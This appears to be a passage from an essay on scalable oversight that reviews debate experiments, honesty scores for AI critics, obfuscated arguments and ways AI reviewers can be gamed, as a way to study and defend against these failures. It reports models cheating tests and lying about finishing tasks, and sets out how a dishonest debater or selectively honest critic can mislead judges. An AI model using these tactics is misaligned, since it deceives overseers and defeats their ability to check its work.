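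Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy group, where a single AI argued for one claim and answered questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Only the rise after debate was statistically significant.

The improvement looks less impressive compared with guessing. The percentages correspond to 38 of the 92 people in the debate group choosing correctly before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had tossed a coin, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. The group also started well below 50%, so some of the rise may be regression to the mean. Final accuracy was 57.6% in the debate group and 48.8% in the consultancy group, a difference that could also be due to chance.

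Combining judges seemed to help. Majority votes by groups of judges were 43.1% accurate before the debates and 62.5% accurate after them. Discussion among the judges didn't improve accuracy further. Confidence also helped predict accuracy. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the sample. An overseer could therefore send the less confident cases to an expert.

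Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had less room to improve because they already got most of the answers right.

Elasky and colleagues got better results with AI judges, but on tasks where a judge can work through an example to see whether the critic is right. A judge can check much less in the text of a debate about the history of supersonic aircraft. When the objection is to a research paper, a judge can test a claimed counterexample but may have to trust the critic about what is normal in the field.

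### Rewarding honest critics

A judge's accuracy also depends on how honest the AI is. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a procedure in which the judge believes whatever the AI claims. The judge would be very accurate on easy questions, because current models usually choose to argue for the correct answer. But the procedure involves no oversight and would fail as soon as the AI had a reason to lie.

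They propose the agent score difference, which measures how much better an AI does by telling the truth. The experimenter runs the procedure twice on each question, telling the AI to argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. The score is

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

where p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that. They come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, and the score is zero.

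The same idea applies to the invented experiment, in which honest objections persuaded the judge to reject 40 of the 50 flawed papers. Suppose misleading objections persuade the judge to reject 35 of the 50 sound ones. Treating these shares as probabilities, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.7), or 0.13, so invented flaws persuade the judge almost as often as real ones. If rebuttals reduce the rejections to 38 flawed papers and 12 sound ones, the score rises to 1.15. Training a critic to persuade this judge would therefore be much safer with rebuttals.

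Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small demonstration with 100 primary-school maths questions, using GPT-4o mini as the judge and other models from 2024 as the AIs under oversight. Their version of the score had a maximum of 2. Debate scored about 1.4, compared with 1.24 for a judge working alone. Consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 1.23 for a judge that read one argument and could not ask questions. Being able to question a dishonest adviser seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

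These scores come from models that lied because the experimenter told them to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might do it better. The researchers also suggest looking at the worst cases, because an average can hide rare failures and a single piece of bad code that gets past the judge could cause serious harm.

### Trials with research papers

Experiments in which people judge research with an AI's help are much less developed. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tried a procedure in which people and an AI check each other's reviews, using one paper. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had rejected the paper in 2025, and its four reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10.

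In one half of the trial, ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a critique without a rating. Four people, who could also open the paper, read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. In the other half, ChatGPT read the original human reviews and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8 from their text. It reported problems in all four reviews, such as superficial comments or inaccurate claims. An experienced area chair, the person who makes the recommendation on a paper, then considered everything and recommended rejection, which was also the conference's decision.

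All four people found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved their work. But two never opened the paper. Like the gpt-oss judge, they may have been summarising the critic's opinion instead of checking it. The four people agreed closely, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because they had all read the same critique. ChatGPT inferred a rating of 8 from that critique and found no problems with it.

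Wang and colleagues call their trial a feasibility study and don't assume that either the human or the AI judgements are correct. With one paper and no known answer, the trial can't show whether anyone judged better with the critique.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give AI safety researchers faulty research, or a faulty model, without telling them about the fault, and see whether they notice it. If they miss fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to catch subtler ones in research by more capable AI. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar red-team exercise in which the people searching for errors have AI assistance.

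The proposal's author now thinks it "mostly doesn't work in its current form", without giving the reasons, and is no longer seriously working on it, but still thinks a similar test might be worth running. One difficulty is that safety researchers who know they are in an experiment will look harder for flaws than they would at work. They would also need to see sound research for comparison. The proposal doesn't include a critic, so it would measure only how well people judge alone.

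No published study appears to have run the full design on real papers. That design compares judges who see objections with judges who don't, on both sound and flawed papers, and includes rebuttals and misleading criticism. The largest studies of AI reviewers measure other things. Kim and colleagues had scientists rate the objections. Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses about the AI reviews at AAAI-26, and respondents preferred these reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Neither result shows whether the criticism helped anyone make a better decision about a paper. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised study of about 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, but it tested whether AI feedback improves the reviews that people write.

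The study closest to the full design is still only planned. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a randomised pilot with 50 students from one laboratory. Each student will submit a review that they can't change afterwards, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same amount of time. The first review gives a baseline for each student, and the equal time means that extra time can't explain a greater improvement with AI feedback. With 25 students in each group, though, the pilot would reliably detect only a large effect, about 0.8 standard deviations. Comparing these two groups also can't test the effects of rebuttals or misleading objections.

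## Whether results on papers carry over to superhuman reasoning

Suppose that the full experiment on papers succeeded, and outsiders with an AI critic judged papers much better than outsiders without one. For Bowman and colleagues, success in an experiment of this kind suggests that, at least in some important ways, the same technique could help align future systems with broadly superhuman abilities. That conclusion needs several further assumptions:

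- The errors that people have found in papers resemble the errors in superhuman work that people would miss.
- A method that catches honest mistakes would also catch arguments built to mislead.
- The success comes from the oversight method, not just from a more capable critic.
- Judging a paper resembles the judgements that overseeing a superhuman AI would require.
- The method keeps working after authors and AI developers start optimising their work to pass it.

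All of these are open to serious objections, but a better-designed test could answer some of them.

### Errors that people can find

An error in a paper can serve as a label only after someone finds it and other people accept that it is real. Labels therefore cover errors that people can find and confirm, while oversight of superhuman AI also has to deal with errors that they can't.

Sandwiching tries to avoid this problem by using judges who couldn't find the error alone. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the usual measure as the gap between non-expert and expert supervision results. If non-experts judge 55% of papers correctly alone and 70% with a critic, and experts judge 85% correctly, the critic closes half of the 30-point gap.

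An experimenter could repeat the test with judges at a growing disadvantage, such as people from a neighbouring field, then undergraduates, then undergraduates with ten minutes per paper. If the critic closed half the gap for the first group but a tenth for the last, there would be little reason to expect it to help with the much larger gap between people and a superhuman AI. If it closed half the gap every time, the result would be encouraging, but applying it to superhuman AI would still be an extrapolation.

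A reviewer who lacks time is probably a poor stand-in for one who lacks understanding. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split it into small tasks and listened to AIs debate it. Human string theorists might be in the same position with superhuman string theory. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the benefits of human-AI collaboration depend heavily on the task, so a critic that helps with one kind of paper may not help with another.

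Using a small AI model as the handicapped judge is cheaper than using a person, but the results may not hold for people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people became more accurate after reading debates, while the smallest model became much less accurate. The experiment also distinguished judges whose general view of the topic was true from those whose view was false. Tests on papers could make the same distinction, because superhuman work may well contradict something the judge believes.

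Some labels mark errors that people had not found without AI. The physicists who wrote the problems for Chandra and colleagues discovered mistakes in their own solutions only after GPT-6 Astra gave different answers. The test can therefore include errors that an AI finds first, as long as people can confirm them.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) evaluate models by having them set mathematics problems for one another and criticise the answers. A critic must supply a "witness", such as a counterexample or a wrong step, that a person can check without following the rest of the answer. When the researchers replaced the human adjudicators with weaker models, the ranking of the competing models stayed consistent.

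If a person confirms an error that a critic reports, the answer is wrong. If no critic finds an error, the answer may still be wrong, and how likely that is depends on how many errors the critics catch. Suppose 30% of papers have a fatal flaw and critics never raise false alarms. About 8% of the papers that pass are flawed if critics catch 80% of the flawed ones, and about 26% if they catch only 20%. Tests on papers can estimate the detection rate for errors that people can confirm, but not for errors that nobody can, so they can't establish how much an overseer should trust a superhuman argument in which no critic has found an error.

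### Arguments built to mislead

Most authors want their results to be right, but an AI trying to mislead its overseers could choose the argument whose flaw is hardest to find.

An AI system can be less trustworthy than a typical author without having an elaborate plan. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed such a task in 29% of samples. These deceptions are fairly crude, and most would be easy to catch.

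Obfuscated arguments are a much harder case. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The researchers found remedies for several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but dishonest debaters could still often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

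Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number that isn't prime but whose factors were unknown. Quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that RSA-2048 is prime picks some number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each claim into smaller ones, and almost every small claim the judge checks will be true. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge with time to check 20 has a 2% chance of checking the false step.

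A judge who rejects every long argument alleged to have a hidden flaw could also reject correct ones. The honest debater's proof that the quick test works also has many steps, and an opponent can allege that one of them is wrong without saying which. Barnes and Christiano say a judge could probably tell these two arguments apart, but they found no such difference in the physics debates. Some honest arguments there had around 30 steps with less than half written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a step to side with the honest debater.

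This is a problem for any test that requires the critic to name a known error, because such a test leaves out arguments whose flaw nobody can locate. Theorems with known counterexamples could fill part of the gap. A counterexample shows that the proof contains a wrong step, even if nobody has found it. An experimenter could show judges the proof without the counterexample, let one AI defend it and another attack it, and see whether the judges reject it. Gehrunger and colleagues' search for counterexamples would be a good source of such proofs, although those proofs were not deliberately obfuscated.

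### What theory has answered since

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. A second AI, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong, and states whether it is too high or too low.
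4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover earns points for correctly identifying the estimator's mistakes.

Suppose the prover makes ten claims, and both AIs know that one is false but not which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true while giving the whole argument a 0% chance. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points and the prover gains little. If the prover splits that claim into ten more in the same way, the estimate will typically be off by about one point.

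In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, an honest prover can lose with a correct argument if small doubts about its parts would overturn the conclusion. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only if the prover can find a "stable" argument, one that small errors are unlikely to overturn. The protocol makes it harder for a false argument to win, but it doesn't give judges a way to recognise a correct argument that is long and fragile.

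*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler procedure for the same class of arguments. The first AI breaks its claim into parts, and the second either shows that the argument is too fragile or picks a part to challenge. The paper's example is a claim that is true if most of the correct papers in a field support it.

Suppose there are 99 papers and the first AI reports that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the AI must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking ten of the 66 at random would expose at least one error about 96% of the time. If the first AI instead reports that 50 papers support the claim, a single error is enough to change the answer, and ten checks would find it only 20% of the time. The second AI can win by pointing this out.

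Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy on every question, while the earlier guarantee held only on average. They also prove that no other procedure can do substantially better if the only human input it can use is verdicts. Further progress therefore requires knowing something about how people judge, such as which kinds of claim they get right.

Fragile arguments are common in mathematics. If a proof needs all 500 of its steps, one wrong step invalidates it. By this measure the proof is as fragile as an argument can be, and the procedure saves no work over checking every step, which a computer can do if somebody translates the proof into a formal language. These debate procedures are more promising for empirical questions with many independent pieces of evidence, where labels are usually less certain.

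An AI can also mislead without making false claims. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, the debaters can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. A critic could, for example, report every real flaw in research that makes a new model look dangerous but only half of the flaws in research that makes it look safe. Its precision would be perfect because all its objections would be correct. To detect the bias, an experimenter would have to compare the critic's recall on papers with different conclusions.

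### Scores that rise with general ability

AISI has asked for tests on which scores don't simply rise with general ability, and finding errors in papers doesn't seem to be such a test. Scores on the equation and proof errors in SPOT have risen quickly, as have scores on other tests.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and planted a flaw in a copy of each, usually by changing about 2% of the text. Models had to pick the sounder design in each of 1,858 pairs. They got credit for a pair only if they chose correctly with the designs shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43% and Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Stronger models generally did better on every type of flaw.

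In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), models had to recognise whether and how a citation misrepresents its source. The average F1 score across ten categories rose from 47 for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to 60 for one with 397 billion. *SciCoQA* (2026), which tests whether models notice mismatches between papers and their code, also found that larger models generally did better. The two exceptions were GPT-5 Mini and the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, which outperformed their larger versions, but too slightly to suggest that general ability doesn't matter.

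Older oversight research had the same problem. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. The correlation was 0.89 for QuALITY, the reading test in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, and 0.78 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed for oversight research.

Critics are improving, but so are the AI systems that need oversight. Suppose a new critic finds 80% of the errors in a fixed set of human papers and its predecessor found 30%. If the new generation of models also makes errors that are much harder to spot, the new critic might still find only 30% of the errors in their work. Testing critics on a fixed set of papers can't reveal this. Experimenters could instead test each critic on research by models of its own generation and see whether recall rises or falls over time.

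Experimenters can also keep the model fixed and change only the method, as in the comparison of Google's Paper Assistant Tool with a single call to the same model. General progress in models can't explain the tool's higher recall in that comparison, although extra computation might. An advantage that persists across several generations of models is better evidence for a method than any single high score.

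### Judgements without clear criteria

The labels that experimenters trust most come from errors with a clear right answer, such as a false lemma. Overseeing AI research also requires what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, and their main example is deciding whether the next AI system is safe. Researchers can't release a possibly dangerous model to see what it does, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests or experiments on deliberately misaligned models. Someone then has to judge how much can be learned about the real system from those results.

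*Tampered ML* comes closer to this kind of judgement, because a model has to decide whether an experiment would support its claim. Models often noticed the planted flaw but gave it too little weight. They sometimes preferred the flawed design because it was more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice. One model noticed that a design used leaked information, then gave the design credit for disclosing the leak.

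Labels also become less reliable as the judgements get harder. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning check a sample of the planted flaws. The checkers accepted 93% of the flaws as real and consequential when at least two of three leading models had chosen correctly, but only 66% when all three had failed. In most of the disputed cases, the checkers agreed that the method had changed but not that it was clearly worse. A benchmark that kept only undisputed flaws would have better labels but fewer of the judgements that overseers find hardest.

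Real oversight is also harder than choosing between two versions. When models rated each design separately, their accuracy fell by 4 to 19 percentage points, and the best model gave the sound version a higher rating only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models did better when the researchers told them that one design contained a flaw, which an overseer wouldn't know in advance.

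Combining evidence from many papers is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing its own goal). Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

Suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, and there is a 20% chance that it is wrong. If it is wrong, their results would have been equally reassuring whether or not the system was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 17% rather than 0.1%. Every calculation in the ten papers could be correct, and a critic that reads one paper at a time might note the assumption only as a minor limitation, if at all.

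Debate doesn't remove this difficulty. Dividing a question into smaller ones helps only if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions. They also argue that existing methods can't properly recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

Tests on papers could include some of this. An experimenter could choose a field in which many studies relied on an assumption that later proved wrong, and give judges only the papers published before the error was discovered. The judges would estimate how likely the field's main conclusion was to be true, with and without a critic. The critic would get credit for making them less confident for the right reason. Such fields are far rarer than flawed papers, and current models have probably already read that the assumptions were wrong.

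Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number. Much of science relies on experiments and formal arguments, and people have a fairly good record of judging it. For conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can do little to evaluate it except think and argue, and their disagreements often persist. Carlsmith considers much AI safety work ordinary experimental science, and is cautiously optimistic about evaluating it. Results on papers should carry over best to this experimental work.

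Science corrects itself over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon it. Retractions and failed replications come from the same slow process. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous AI system before anyone discovers the error. Overseers might therefore have to judge a system's safety correctly without the later evidence that makes papers a useful test.

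### Optimising for the critic

A critic's score applies only to papers whose authors weren't trying to satisfy that critic. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 serious errors, and the critic can find 70 of them. If the authors run the critic and correct everything it finds, the published papers are much better, but the critic misses all 30 remaining errors, so its recall on those papers is zero. If the authors instead reword the 70 passages until the critic stops objecting, its recall is also zero, but the papers are no better. An overseer who sees only that the critic has no objections can't tell whether the 70 errors were corrected or hidden.

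Training on human approval can have the same effect without anyone intending to deceive, because it leaves the errors that reviewers miss. AI judges have blind spots too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) examines models trained on the verdicts of AI judges without an answer key. If checking an answer is harder than producing a plausible one, a stronger judge or a more varied group of judges doesn't solve the problem.

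As a remedy, it proposes that the judge commit to an answer before seeing the model's. For an empirical paper, the judge could analyse the data before reading the results. This works only if the judge can do the task independently, which overseers of superhuman work often couldn't. The experiments didn't include debate, in which an opponent might expose the error.

In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Jessica Hullman (2026) of Northwestern University applies a similar argument to peer review. Hullman examined 23 papers that connect machine-detectable signals to research quality. Some of these signals are basic integrity checks, such as whether the citations exist and the code reproduces the reported numbers. Failing one is a good reason for concern, but a paper can pass and still be poor research. Other proposals use signals such as preregistration,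 or whether a result survives changes to the analysis, to decide which research deserves attention.

Hullman objects that authors will put more effort into whatever a machine can detect and less into what it can't, such as better theory. Hullman also cites experimental evidence that authors can manipulate AI reviewers. Some researchers want to ban automated reviews until somebody builds a reviewer that resists such manipulation. Hullman thinks such a reviewer is impossible because no fixed set of detectable signals defines good science. Hullman instead recommends that developers state what each signal is supposed to measure, which decision it should inform and how authors might adapt to it.

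How useful a piece of evidence is depends on the decision it informs. Hullman used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to calculate the value of knowing whether a result was significant and whether it had replicated. Both facts helped to identify studies with a strong signal relative to noise, but neither helped to decide whether the reported direction of an effect was right.

Specific objections should be harder to game than general signs of quality. If a critic gives a counterexample to a lemma, the author has to correct the lemma, drop it or make it vaguer, and a judge can watch for vagueness. Experimenters can also keep some critics private and use them only for testing. If authors or models improve according to the public critic but not the private ones, they have probably learned to satisfy the public critic. Private critics offer limited protection, because different AI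 critics tend to miss the same errors.

### Research that AI already writes

The case for using papers is strongest if the aim is to oversee AI research at about the level of human experts. Carlsmith argues for aiming at this level first, because AI systems that can safely do expert-level safety research could then help with more capable ones. Overseers at that stage would read proofs, experiments and statistical analyses much like those in today's papers, and human experts could still settle many disputes.

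Papers also have real errors that competent people made and missed. An early preprint of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on debate, for example, had an error in its main theorem because the definition of a stable argument used the wrong kind of probability. Three of the current co-authors found and fixed it. An experimenter could give the early version to a critic that had never seen the correction, and test whether the critic's objections help a computer scientist from another field notice that the theorem doesn't hold. This would be a realistic test of overseeing safety research in which experts already know exactly what was wrong.

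Human-written papers are an imperfect match for AI-written ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to make some mistakes that people wouldn't. An AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Reviewers may overlook such mistakes even when they are easy to fix. Experimenters should therefore include AI-written papers, and can label many of the errors in them by re-running the code or checking the proofs.

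An oversight method's failure on papers would carry over to superhuman work more reliably than its success. If outsiders with an AI critic still can't recognise a fatal flaw that an honest author made and an expert can explain in a paragraph, there is little reason to trust the method with a longer argument by a more capable system that might be trying to hide flaws in it.
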